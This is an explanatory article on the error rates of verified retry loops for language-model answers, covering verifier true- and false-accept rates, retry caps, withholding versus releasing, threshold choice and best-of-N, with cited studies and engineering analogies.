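# Error rates of verified retries compared with a single unchecked model answer

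## The retry loop and how its errors are counted

Large language models get some answers wrong, and in an unchecked attempt the program sends the user the model's first answer without testing it. Verified retry is a common remedy. A verifier, which may be a test suite, a set of rules or another model, checks each answer before the user sees it. If the verifier rejects the answer, the model tries again, and after a fixed number of rejections the program stops without returning an answer. How much this improves on an unchecked attempt depends on the model, the verifier and how one counts the requests that never get an answer.

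The pattern has several names. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, lists it as "generate, verify, repair" and "validated retry". Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, define a "bounded loop" as a worker that attempts the task, an independent gate that passes or fails the attempt, and a declared budget. They want the gate outside the worker's control because, in the dominant agent frameworks, a step ends when the model reports that it has finished.

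### The loop, step by step

*An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (Rao, Swarnakar and Syed, 2026) describes an assistant that uses a loop to answer questions about Chicago's public crime records, which cover about 8.6 million incidents. Someone who doesn't know SQL, the language of database queries, can ask it how many thefts the city recorded in 2024, for example.

1. The model reads the question and the table definitions and writes a query.
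2. A validator rejects any query that contains a data-changing command such as DELETE. It puts the rest through EXPLAIN, a command that makes the database plan a query without running it.
3. If the query passes, the program runs it and the user gets a summary of the result in plain English.
4. If the query fails, the error message goes back to the model, which writes a new query.
5. After three failed queries the program stops and asks the user to rephrase the question.

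Each complete query is one attempt. The retry cap, K, is the largest number of attempts allowed for one request, including the first, so here K = 3. Many published caps exclude the first attempt. For example, *Query Carefully* (2025), another SQL pipeline, allows three corrections after the first query, which makes K = 4.

The error message in step 4 matters because it changes the input. *Hybrid AI Patterns* points out that at temperature zero, the same input gets the same reply. Rao and colleagues used that setting to keep random variation low.

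When the Chicago loop used a one-sentence prompt, a third of the first queries failed validation, mainly because the model left out the quotation marks that the column names needed. With detailed instructions, about 1% failed. Across all runs, 160 first queries failed, and a later attempt always passed within the cap. Yet four to six of the 96 test questions per run still came back with a wrong result. For example, one question asked how many districts had reported a crime in each year, but the query returned a single overall figure. That query runs without error, and EXPLAIN cannot detect the misreading. *PV-SQL* (2026) goes further by extracting constraints from the user's question and checking that the query contains a matching construct for each.

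### Policies that resemble it

Other methods also call a model several times per request, but their error rates follow different rules. One method is to generate N answers, score them all and release the highest-scoring. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, call this ranking and distinguish it from verification, which judges each answer on its own against a criterion of correctness. Ranking releases an answer even when all N are wrong, whereas a retry loop can end with nothing to release. Papers don't always use these terms the same way. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "verifier score" for the number used to rank the candidates, so a published result about verifiers may concern only ranking.

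Majority voting needs no verifier. The model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is chosen, which works for a number or a multiple-choice letter but poorly for an essay. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, call the general scheme parallel scaling, in which the model produces candidates independently and a selection step picks one. The retry loop generates candidates one at a time and stops when the verifier accepts one.

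Resending a request after a network failure does not use up one of the K attempts, because there is no answer to judge yet, but it does add to the bill. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a harness, the program that surrounds a model and manages its calls, that resends a failed request after a delay of between half a second and about 32 seconds. If each layer of the program retries on its own, the counts multiply, so three attempts with up to four sends each can result in twelve calls.

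### The four results of a check

An attempt is right or wrong, and the verifier accepts or rejects it. Three rates settle how often each combination occurs. The success rate p is the probability that one attempt is correct. The true-accept rate t is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct attempt, and the false-accept rate f is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Take, purely for illustration, a model with p = 80% and a verifier with t = 90% and f = 25%. Out of 100 attempts one would expect:

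| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer (80) | 72 | 8 |
| Wrong answer (20) | 5 | 15 |

The acceptance rate s adds up the accepted column: s = tp + f(1 − p), here 77%.

Papers use different names for these rates. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses true and false positive rates. *FormaFin* (2026), a system that checks language models' financial analyses against formulas, reports the complements, with "errors caught" equal to 1 − f and "false flags" equal to 1 − t. Confusing f with the share of accepted answers that are wrong is a more serious mistake. In the table, f is 5 out of 20, or 25%, while the wrong share of accepted answers is 5 out of 77, or 6.5%. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) reports the wrong share for one model, Ornith. On tasks whose prompts had no runnable examples,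 9 of its 16 accepted Python answers failed the final tests. Calculating f from this result would also require the number of wrong answers the check rejected.

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) defines a soundness error as accepting a false claim and a completeness error as rejecting an honest proof of a true one. An ideal verifier is both sound, meaning it accepts no wrong answers (f = 0), and complete, meaning it accepts every right answer (t = 1). Either property is easy to get alone, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

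Proof checkers for formal mathematics are the standard example of a sound verifier, and Stroebl and colleagues class them as "oracles" for that reason. Unit tests, which run a program on a handful of inputs, are unsound whenever a bug lies outside those inputs. A language model acting as verifier can both reject correct answers and miss flaws, and *Trust but Verify* (2026) ties both failures to questions near the limit of the verifier's competence. Soundness also depends on what counts as "right". Every query that passed the Chicago validator executed, so the validator made no false acceptances in those runs if "right" means only that the query runs, but it is plainly unsound as a judge of whether the query answers the user's question.

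If the verifier accepts a wrong answer, the loop returns it as an accepted answer. If the verifier rejects a right answer, the model has to produce another, which takes time and money. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, writes that in a retry loop rejected correct answers "cost throughput, not precision". Stroebl and colleagues similarly point out that one can keep sampling until the verifier accepts a right answer.

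False rejections can also raise the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If t in the example fell from 90% to 45%, the verifier would accept 36 right answers and the same 5 wrong ones, and the wrong share would rise from 6.5% to about 12%. A false rejection also gives the loop another chance to produce a wrong answer that passes. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* gives this warning, although in its own tests the check never rejected a right first answer. If attempts are capped, a false rejection on the last one leaves the user with no answer even though the model had produced a right one. Still, each accepted error requires a false acceptance, which is hard to notice. False rejections show up as extra calls, but after a false acceptance, as Bhardwaj and colleagues observe, the system reports success and gives no sign of a problem.

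### When every attempt fails

A request is unresolved when the verifier has rejected all K attempts. The designer has to choose what happens to unresolved requests, and the choice changes the error rate.

The program can withhold an answer. The Chicago assistant would do this by asking the user to rephrase. *VeriMath* (2026), which generates mathematics questions for school assessments, returns a question as rejected once it reaches its repair limit. Withholding adds no wrong answers, but it leaves the user without an answer.

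The loop can instead release the last attempt even though the verifier rejected it. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, the model produced up to ten solutions, and the tenth became the final answer if the verifier accepted none. In the table above, 15 of the 23 rejected attempts (65%) are wrong, compared with 20% of unchecked attempts. With K = 1, this policy is equivalent to using an unchecked attempt, because it releases the answer whatever the verifier decides.

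Escalation hands the request to a human reviewer. *Hybrid AI Patterns* allows escalation to either a person or a stronger model. *RegenHarness* (2026), a design for robot agents, requires escalation or termination once the recovery budget is used up, and does not allow another automatic try. Reviewers also make mistakes, so escalated requests still add some wrong answers to the total.

### Two error rates, and the number they leave out

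Suppose a policy handles N requests and releases C correct answers and E wrong ones. Errors per request, E/N, is the risk that someone who sends a request will get a wrong answer. Errors per released answer, E/(C + E), is the risk that an answer someone has received is wrong.

Research on selective prediction, the study of systems that may decline to answer, calls the share of questions answered *coverage* and errors per released answer *selective risk*. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970 on when a classifier should refuse to classify. The formulas in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) use the same counts as above, with coverage equal to (C + E)/N, so errors per request equals coverage times selective risk. A policy can therefore lower its errors per request just by answering fewer questions. If a system never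 answers, its errors per request is zero and its errors per released answer is undefined.

Suppose 100 requests go to the same model and verifier at ordinary settings, and every new attempt has the same chances as the first. The first attempt releases 72 right answers and 5 wrong ones, leaving 23 requests to retry. The second adds about 16.6 right answers and 1.2 wrong ones, leaving about 5.3 requests. The third adds about 3.8 right answers and 0.3 wrong ones, and about 1.2 requests end unresolved.

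| Policy, per 100 requests | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | No answer | Errors per request | Errors per released answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked attempt | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| One attempt, withhold if rejected | 72 | 5 | 23 | 5% | 6.5% |
| Up to three attempts, then withhold | 92.4 | 6.4 | 1.2 | 6.4% | 6.5% |
| Up to three attempts, then release the last | 92.8 | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2% | 7.2% |

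The single check has the lowest error rate per request, at 5%, because it leaves 23 requests unanswered. It also releases fewer right answers than no check at all. Allowing two more attempts releases about 20 more right answers and 1.4 more wrong ones, a trade most users would accept. The error rate per released answer stays the same because each round of attempts has the same mix of right and wrong answers among those it accepts. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact law for the accepted errors and retry costs of an imperfect verifier, and the general formula comes from the same method of counting.

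Errors per released answer can also make a policy look better than it is. The weakest model that *FormaFin* checked, an untuned Mistral-7B, answered only 24.1% of questions correctly, yet 99.0% of the answers that passed the check were right. The 1% error rate excludes at least three quarters of the questions, which must have gone unanswered. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) objects to measuring accuracy only over answered questions because this omits the coverage lost to abstentions. A fair comparison with the unchecked attempt has to report the number of correct answers released alongside the error rate.

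The Chicago assistant shows that even both error rates together can mislead. Besides the retry loop, it had a keyword filter meant to reject irrelevant questions, and in every run the filter rejected the same eight legitimate ones. ("Which year had the highest number of homicide offenses?" contained none of the action phrases on its list.) With detailed prompts, the assistant got 94.7% of the 88 questions it answered right, or 86.8% of all 96. A plain version with no filter, check or retry got 92.2% of the 96 right. Per run, the full assistant returned about 83 right results and 5 wrong ones, while the plain version returned about 88 right and 6 wrong, and one or two of its queries failed to run. The full assistant had the lower error rate on either measure but gave users about five fewer right results. A model graded the results that did not exactly match the reference, and nobody audited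 its decisions, so a difference of one wrong result means little. The filter caused all eight refusals, since no question used up its three attempts. Rao and colleagues did not test a version with retries and no filter, so we don't know how many right results the loop alone would have delivered.

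## The error rate when every attempt has the same chance of success

In the example above, 6.5% of the released answers were wrong whether the loop was capped at one attempt or three. The cap made no difference because the calculation assumed that every attempt had the same p, t and f and was independent of the others. Under those assumptions, a short formula gives the error rate for any model, verifier and cap.

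The assumptions require the model to sample its answers with some randomness and to see the same prompt each time, without the rejected answer or an error message. They don't fit the Chicago assistant, which passed error messages back to the model. They also require all requests to be equally hard, which real requests never are. Working out this simple case first is still useful because it isolates the effects of the verifier and the cap.

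### Adding up the attempts

On each attempt, the verifier accepts a right answer with probability tp, accepts a wrong one with probability f(1 − p), or rejects the attempt with probability 1 − s. The loop makes attempt number j only if the verifier rejected the j − 1 attempts before it, so it gets that far with probability (1 − s)^(j − 1). The chance that it releases a wrong answer on attempt j is therefore

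(1 − s)^(j − 1) × f(1 − p).

Adding this up from j = 1 to j = K gives errors per request. Only the first factor changes from one attempt to the next, and those factors add up to

1 + (1 − s) + (1 − s)^2 + … + (1 − s)^(K − 1) = (1 − (1 − s)^K)/s.

Each term in this sum is the probability that the loop makes the corresponding attempt, so the total is also the mean number of attempts per request. Multiplying this mean by f(1 − p) gives the average number of wrong answers per request, and multiplying it by tp gives the average number of right answers.

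| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Unresolved requests | (1 − s)^K |
| Mean attempts per request | (1 − (1 − s)^K)/s |
| Right answers per request | (tp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^K) |
| Errors per request | (f(1 − p)/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^K) |
| Errors per released answer | f(1 − p)/s |

K drops out of the last row, because a larger cap adds right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

When every attempt has the same chance of success, an answer accepted on the third attempt is as likely to be right as one accepted on the first. Zhao and colleagues prove that the number of rejected attempts is independent of whether the accepted answer is correct. If some requests are harder than others, however, earlier rejections are a reason to distrust an answer.

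Several papers from 2026 contain these formulas, each for a slightly different policy. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) studies a system that generates N answers, checks them all and submits one of the accepted answers at random. The probability of submitting a right answer is (tp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), the same as for a retry loop with a cap of N. In the proof, each candidate gets a random arrival time, so picking an accepted candidate at random is the same as picking the accepted candidate that arrived first. A retry loop also takes the first accepted answer, but it stops there instead of generating the rest. Replacing tp with f(1 − p) in the success formula gives the error formula.

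Iyengar also estimated the saving by simulating both policies on programming-contest problems, using success and acceptance rates measured from real programs. Stopping at the first acceptance changed the share of solved problems by less than 0.25 percentage points. It used 95% of a small budget and 75% of a large one.

Zhao and colleagues study a loop with no cap on attempts, which releases a wrong answer with probability f(1 − p)/s after an average of 1/s attempts. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the closest match, a policy that caps the number of attempts and stops without an answer when they run out. They count both unresolved requests and accepted errors as failures. They conclude that more retries leave fewer requests unresolved, but that making the accepted results more reliable requires a different way of generating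 or checking them.

The formula for mean attempts has had one fairly direct test. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, work through chains of modular arithmetic on numbers of up to 16 digits. An error-free program checked the result after every 1, 4 or 16 steps, and the model redid any segment that failed. With a perfect verifier, s equals p, so the mean number of attempts should be 1/p. They had estimated beforehand that the model got 4.9% of steps wrong, which puts the success rate for a 16-step segment at about 45%. For segments of 1, 4 and 16 steps, the predicted mean numbers of attempts were 1.051, 1.222 and 2.230, and the measured means were 1.049, 1.208 and 2.083.

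The predictions agree well with the results for the short segments but are about 7% too high for the longest. Zhao and colleagues report that the share of wrong samples varied sharply between points in the chain, so the assumption of equal chances was only approximate even in this artificial task. Because a perfect check never accepts a wrong answer, the experiment could test only the number of attempts, not the error rate.

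### A strong model and a weak one

If a model's success rate is 80% and a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, then tp = 0.76 and f(1 − p) = 0.02, so s = 0.78 and the verifier rejects 22% of attempts. With a cap of three attempts, 0.22^3, or 1.1%, of requests end unresolved. The mean number of attempts is (1 − 0.0106)/0.78, or about 1.27, so 1.27 × 0.02, or 2.5%, of requests end in a released error.

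When the same verifier checks a model whose success rate is 20%, tp = 0.19 and f(1 − p) = 0.08, so the verifier rejects 73% of attempts.

| Success rate and policy | Right, per 100 requests | Wrong, per 100 requests | Unresolved, per 100 requests | Errors per released answer | Mean attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, unchecked | 80.0 | 20.0 | 0 | 20% | 1 |
| 80%, K = 1 | 76.0 | 2.0 | 22.0 | 2.6% | 1 |
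| 80%, K = 3 | 96.4 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.6% | 1.27 |
| 80%, K = 10 | 97.4 | 2.6 | under 0.1 | 2.6% | 1.28 |
| 20%, unchecked | 20.0 | 80.0 | 0 | 80% | 1 |
| 20%, K = 1 | 19.0 | 8.0 | 73.0 | 29.6% | 1 |
| 20%, K = 3 | 43.0 | 18.1 | 38.9 | 29.6% | 2.26 |
| 20%, K = 10 | 67.3 | 28.4 | 4.3 | 29.6% | 3.54 |

For the strong model, allowing up to three attempts removes seven-eighths of the errors and returns 16 more right answers per 100 requests. This takes about a quarter more model calls, plus the checking.

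The weak model's errors fall from 80% to 18.1% of requests, and it returns more than twice as many right answers as before. But 39% of requests get no answer, and 29.6% of the answers that users do get are wrong. Those answers are less reliable than unchecked answers from the strong model, which are wrong only 20% of the time. No cap can change that, because right answers can never exceed tp/s of all requests (70.4% here and 97.4% for the strong model). Iyengar calls this limit the precision ceiling.

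Raising the cap on attempts resolves more requests, and these additional answers are right or wrong in a fixed ratio. The ratio is 0.76 to 0.02 for the strong model, or 38 right answers for each wrong one, and 0.19 to 0.08 for the weak model, or about 2.4 right answers for each wrong one. Raising the cap from three attempts to ten with the weak model resolves about 35 more requests per 100, of which about 24 end in a right answer and about 10 in a wrong one.

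Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose an unresolved request counts as zero and a wrong answer cancels out the benefit of five right ones. Then every attempt by the strong model is worth making, but no attempt by the weak model is, including the first. The number of earlier failures doesn't affect whether another attempt is worth making, because the next attempt has the same prospects as the first. This remains true if each attempt has a constant price. So on these assumptions a cap doesn't protect against errors. The reason for a cap must be a deadline, a spending limit, or the suspicion that a request the model has already failed three times is harder than most.

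The risk that a request ends in a wrong answer grows with the cap on attempts, even though the error rate among released answers stays constant. Bhardwaj and colleagues are describing this risk when they write that a validator's false-accept probability "compounds across attempts". It grows fastest when the model can't do the task at all (p = 0). Every attempt is then wrong, s equals f, and errors per request become 1 − (1 − f)^K. A verifier with f = 10% would release a wrong answer for 27% of requests within three attempts and for 65% within ten, and every released answer would be wrong, whatever the cap. When the model is often right, a right answer usually ends the loop before a wrong one is accepted, so the strong model's errors per request never rise above 2.6%.

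### The odds of an error and the break-even point

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the number of wrong answers for each right one. For an unchecked attempt the odds of an error are (1 − p)/p. For an answer released by the loop they are

f(1 − p)/(tp) = (f/t) × (1 − p)/p.

So the verifier multiplies the odds of an error by f/t, whatever the model and whatever the cap. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, which here is the verifier's acceptance of the answer. In the two cases above, f/t is 0.10/0.95, so the odds shrink by a factor of 9.5. The strong model goes from one wrong answer per 4 right ones to one per 38, and the weak model goes from 4 wrong answers per right one to 0.42. The error rate falls nearly eightfold for the strong model and less than threefold for the weak one, even though the odds shrink by the same factor.

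The odds form also shows how good a verifier needs to be. For a target error rate d among released answers, f must be no higher than

t × p/(1 − p) × d/(1 − d).

Zhao and colleagues derive this bound for a chain of steps, and a single request is the simplest case. With t = 95% and a target of 1%, the strong model needs a verifier that accepts at most 3.8% of wrong answers. The weak model needs one that accepts at most 0.24%, a limit 16 times stricter. Allowing more retries doesn't relax that limit, because the bound doesn't depend on K.

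When is the loop better than no check at all? Its released answers are wrong less often than unchecked attempts if

f(1 − p)/s < 1 − p.

If p lies strictly between 0 and 1 and the verifier accepts at least some attempts, the error rate with verified retries, f(1 − p)/s, is below the single-answer error rate, 1 − p, exactly when f < s. Since s = tp + f(1 − p) is a weighted average of t and f, this holds exactly when f < t. The verifier therefore lowers the error rate if it is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, and raises it if the reverse is true.

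This standard is easy to meet. A verifier that accepts 30% of right answers and 29% of wrong ones meets it, but would only reduce the strong model's error rate from 20% to 19.5%, and the loop would need more than three attempts on average to get an accepted answer.

If f equals t, accepting an answer gives no information about whether it is right. If a coin toss decided, for example, both rates would be 50%, and three attempts by the strong model would give 70 right answers, 17.5 wrong ones and 12.5 unresolved requests per 100. Errors per request would fall from 20% to 17.5%, but only because some requests got no answer. Of the released answers, 20% would still be wrong, the same as without the coin.

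A capped loop that withholds unresolved requests can reduce errors per request even when its verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of the strong model's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. With one attempt, 12% of requests end in a released error, compared with 20% for an unchecked answer, but only 40% end in a right answer, and 23.1% of released answers are wrong. Errors per request rise to 17.8% with two attempts and 20.5% with three, at which point both error rates are higher than with no check. For this kind of loop, f < t therefore guarantees fewer errors per request than an unchecked attempt but isn't necessary. Without a cap, the condition is both necessary and sufficient, because every request gets an answer and the two error rates are the same.

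### Releasing the last attempt anyway

A loop that releases its last attempt whatever the verifier decides amounts to K − 1 checked attempts followed by an unchecked one. It gets as far as the unchecked attempt with probability (1 − s)^(K − 1). The error rate, which is now the same per request and per released answer, is

(f(1 − p)/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^(K − 1)) + (1 − p) × (1 − s)^(K − 1).

Zhao and colleagues give an equivalent expression and call its second term "the price of the cap". The formula is a weighted average of the error rate among accepted answers and the error rate of an unchecked attempt, so it is below 1 − p exactly when f < t, provided K is at least 2.

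With the strong model and a cap of three, the loop reaches the unchecked last attempt 4.8% of the time, and the error rate is 3.4%. If the loop withheld that last answer, it would return a wrong answer on 2.5% of requests. With the weak model, the loop reaches the unchecked attempt 53% of the time, and the error rate is 56.5%.

An answer the verifier has just rejected is usually wrong. With the weak model, 38.9 requests per 100 would have been unresolved, and releasing the last attempt gives 38.4 of them a wrong answer and 0.5 a right one. With the strong model, about 0.9 requests per 100 get a wrong answer and 0.2 a right one, so more than four in five of the extra answers are still wrong. A program that must return something could at least tell the user that the answer failed its check.

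If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer (f = 0), a loop that withholds every answer it can't verify has an error rate of zero for any model and any cap, but it leaves a share (1 − tp)^K of requests unresolved. For the weak model with t = 95%, that share is 53.1% after three attempts, and it takes 15 attempts to bring it below 5%. If the same loop releases its third attempt whether or not it passes verification, 52.5% of requests end in a wrong answer.

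Within three attempts, the sound verifier gives the weak model 46.9 right answers per 100 requests, and the verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers gives it 43.0. About 4 of the unsound verifier's 18.1 wrong answers therefore replaced right answers that the loop would have found by continuing, and the other 14 replaced reported failures. Iyengar proves that the loss of right answers can never exceed K × f(1 − p). With a small cap and a low f, an imperfect verifier therefore finds nearly as many right answers as a sound one, and someone who counts only right answers could easily miss the difference between them.

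### The same ratio in older engineering

Factories had the same problem long before language models existed. If an inspector passes good items with probability t and defective ones with probability f, the fraction of shipped items that are defective is f(1 − p)/s, where p is the share of items produced that are good and s = pt + (1 − p)f is the share that pass inspection. If 2% of items are defective and the inspector passes 98% of the good ones and 15% of the bad ones, about 0.3% of shipped items will be defective. A factory that scraps each rejected item and makes another until enough pass to fill the order is running a retry loop with no cap, and its defect rate stays at about 0.3%.

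Data networks use the same loop to deal with noise. In automatic repeat request (ARQ), the sender adds check bits to each block of data, and the receiver requests the block again if the data and check bits disagree. An intact block always passes, so t = 1. A damaged block passes only if its data and check bits still agree, which engineers call an undetected error. The share of accepted blocks that are damaged is f(1 − p)/(p + f(1 − p)), the retry formula with t = 1.

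Lin, Costello and Miller (1984) surveyed these protocols in *Automatic-repeat-request error-control schemes*. According to the abstract of the NASA report version, *Automatic-repeat-request error control schemes* (1983), a properly chosen code can make transmission "virtually error-free". If noise scrambled a block completely, a 32-bit check would let it pass about once in 4.3 billion times. Even if the line damaged four blocks in five this way, an accepted block would have only about a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong. The weak model above fails just as often, but 29.6% of its accepted answers are wrong. Nearly all of the difference comes from f, because random noise rarely produces a block that fits its check bits, whereas a language model's wrong answers often look like right ones.

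Recovery blocks, which Brian Randell's group at Newcastle developed in the 1970s, brought verified retries to software. A program runs its main routine and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, the program restores the data to its earlier state and runs another routine that does the same job in a different way. If every routine fails, it reports a failure to the program that called it. The number of routines corresponds to K, and a wrong result that passes the acceptance test is a released error.

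Recovery blocks need several routines because an ordinary program will usually fail in the same way again on the same data. The routines differ in their success rates and in the kinds of mistake they make, so the error rate among accepted results can change from one routine to the next. With a weak backup routine, results accepted after a failure would be less reliable than results accepted on the first attempt. A language model that samples its answers can produce a different attempt from the same prompt, so it is possible to retry with a single model and use one value of p for every attempt.

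## How strict checks and repeated checks change the error rate

To reduce errors per released answer with the same model, a designer has to lower f/t, the factor by which the verifier multiplies the odds of an error, because raising the retry cap doesn't reduce them. The designer can try to lower f/t by making the check stricter or by checking each answer several times. Either change usually makes the verifier reject more right answers too, so the loop needs more attempts.

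### Scores and thresholds

Many verifiers produce a score, such as a rating from 0 to 10, and the program accepts an answer if its score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both t, the share of correct answers accepted, and f, the share of wrong answers accepted. A plot of t against f across all thresholds is called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. At the top right corner, both rates are 100% and the program accepts every answer, which is the same as not checking. At the bottom left corner, it accepts none. A score unrelated to correctness gives a straight diagonal line between these corners.

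A straight line from the origin to a point on the curve has slope t/f, and a verifier with that threshold divides the odds of an error by that slope. If the curve is concave, meaning that it flattens steadily from left to right, a stricter threshold never gives a flatter line, so it never raises the error rate. But the line can't get steeper than the curve itself is at the origin. If L is the slope there, the lowest error rate that retries can approach is

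(1 − p)/(Lp + 1 − p).

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves this limit for a loop with no cap on attempts. The one exception is when some right answers score higher than every wrong one. A strict enough threshold then removes all errors with a finite amount of compute.

The table shows a hypothetical scorer at four thresholds, applied to the strong model from the previous section (p = 80%). At the moderate threshold, the scorer has the same t and f as the verifier in that section.

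| Threshold | f | t | Errors per released answer | Mean attempts, no cap | Right answers per 100 requests, K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 30% | 99% | 7.0% | 1.17 | 79.2 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| Moderate | 10% | 95% | 2.6% | 1.28 | 76.0 | 96.4 | 97.4 |
| Strict | 2% | 60% | 0.8% | 2.07 | 48.0 | 85.5 | 99.0 |
| Extreme | 0.5% | 15% | 0.8% | 8.26 | 12.0 | 31.8 | 71.9 |

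Going from the moderate threshold to the strict one removes about two-thirds of the errors and takes about 60% more attempts. The extreme threshold takes four times as many attempts as the strict one but does not reduce the error rate further, because t and f both fall to a quarter of their previous values and t/f stays at 30. If the curve runs straight from the extreme threshold to the origin, 0.8% is the lowest error rate this scorer can give the strong model. For the weak model (p = 20%), the limit is 11.8%, and reaching it takes an average of 7.4 attempts.

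The best threshold also depends on the cap on attempts. With one attempt, the strict threshold returns 48 right answers per 100 requests, but with ten it returns 99, more than any other threshold in the table. Iyengar found a similar pattern with a coding agent on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, where a language model scored each proposed fix. With one attempt, accepting only fixes that scored at least 0.5 cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some correct fixes and the agent could not try again. This comparison counts only correct fixes, so it does not measure the benefit of stopping wrong ones. Iyengar's planning method used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

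A common rule in statistics is to choose the threshold with the largest t − f, known as Youden's index. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, show how the index enters the error rate of a retry loop. In the simplest case their result reduces to

errors per released answer = (1 − p) × (1 − p(t − f)/s).

The threshold with the largest Youden's index (t − f) doesn't always give the fewest errors, because the acceptance rate s also changes with the threshold. In the table, the index is 0.85 at the moderate threshold and 0.58 at the strict one, yet the strict one has about a third of the errors. Youden's index gives equal weight to accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, but a loop that allows more attempts can make up for a low t.

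### Why results with few attempts don't predict results with many

With no cap on attempts, the loop makes 1/s attempts on average, where s is the probability that the check accepts an attempt. An experiment that uses few attempts per answer therefore tests only a lenient threshold. It covers the part of the ROC curve near the top right corner, but the error limit depends on the part near the origin.

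Suppose a team has tested the lenient and moderate thresholds in the table and nothing stricter. The curve could run straight from the moderate point to the origin, in which case t/f stays at 9.5 and the error rate stays at 2.6%, however strict the threshold. It could also continue to the left along the line through the two tested points, so that t is still 93% when f reaches zero. A threshold there would remove every error and require only 1.34 attempts per answer. Both curves are concave and fit the test results exactly.

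Dorner and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general. If accuracy is still rising at the highest number of attempts tested, the results can fit both a concave curve that shows no further improvement and one that approaches perfect accuracy as attempts increase without limit. If the curve needn't be concave, accuracy could fall to zero, because the highest-scoring answers could all be wrong.

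Researchers tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and MATH500, a harder set. The verifier was a language model that reasoned about each answer and rated it from 0 to 10. In most tests, they averaged five ratings per answer to get a finer score. For a few GSM8K questions, they scored 1,000 answers each, estimated the ROC curve and used it to predict the accuracy of a retry loop. The predictions were close, with errors below one percentage point for a question that Llama-3.2-3B answered. The test wasn't demanding, because the same 1,000 answers supplied both the curve and the simulated retries.

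In the more informative runs on the full datasets, Dorner and colleagues generated answers with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and counted a request as wrong if it was still unresolved after 25 attempts. On GSM8K, using Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-32B as the verifier gave the same accuracy when lenient thresholds kept the average number of attempts low, even though the second model is eight times the size of the first. Stricter thresholds led to more attempts and a noticeable gap in accuracy between the two.

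Strictness also had a practical limit in the experiments. Even when the program accepted only answers with full marks, the loop often stopped after a few attempts. When a verifier gives full marks freely, wrong answers can get the same top score as right ones, and no stricter threshold can separate them.

### Accepting an answer or choosing the highest score

Ranking, which releases the highest-scoring of N answers, needs no threshold. It is usually called best-of-N, and for two answers its accuracy is

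p² + 2p(1 − p)A,

where A is the probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. It equals the area under the ROC curve. For the invented scorer above, A is about 96% if straight lines join the points, so the better of two answers from the strong model is wrong 5.3% of the time. The retry loop with the strict threshold also uses about two attempts on average, but only 0.8% of its answers are wrong.

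The retry loop does better because it tries again only when an answer scores badly, and it can make a third or fourth attempt if needed. Best-of-two makes a second attempt on every request, even when the first answer scores well. Dorner and colleagues prove that retries are at least as accurate as best-of-N when the curve is concave, there is no cap on attempts, and both methods use the same number of attempts on average. Both methods approach the same limit as the number of attempts grows. On both datasets, retries were ahead at first and best-of-N caught up with more attempts.

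Best-of-N still has practical advantages. It can generate all its answers at once, the amount of computation is known in advance, and it always returns an answer. Mukherjee and colleagues also reach a more qualified conclusion when they limit how far the released answers may depart from the model's usual mix of answers. They find that rejection-based methods suit tight limits, while methods like best-of-N are preferable under loose ones.

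On SWE-Bench Verified, Iyengar found that submitting the highest-scoring fix resolved more issues than any tested threshold whenever the agent made at least two attempts. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares an uncapped loop with best-of-N at equal average cost. Iyengar gave both methods the same number of generated fixes and counted it as a failure when none reached the threshold.

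Picking the highest-scoring answer is risky when the top scores are unreliable. Iyengar tested Weaver, a system that combines the scores of many weak verifiers, on MATH-500 and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MATH-500 the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% when model judges accepted or rejected the answers. On GPQA that answer was right about 43% of the time, below the 46–49% for a single call to a judge.

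### Requiring every check to accept

A designer can also keep the threshold where it is and check each answer m times, releasing it only if every check accepts. If the checks are independent, the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers become t^m and f^m, and the odds of an error become

(f/t)^m × (1 − p)/p.

Independence here means that once we know whether an answer is right, the result of one check gives no information about the result of another. Zhao and colleagues prove the formula and show that each extra check lowers the odds exactly when f is above zero and below t. If f is zero, one check already removes every error.

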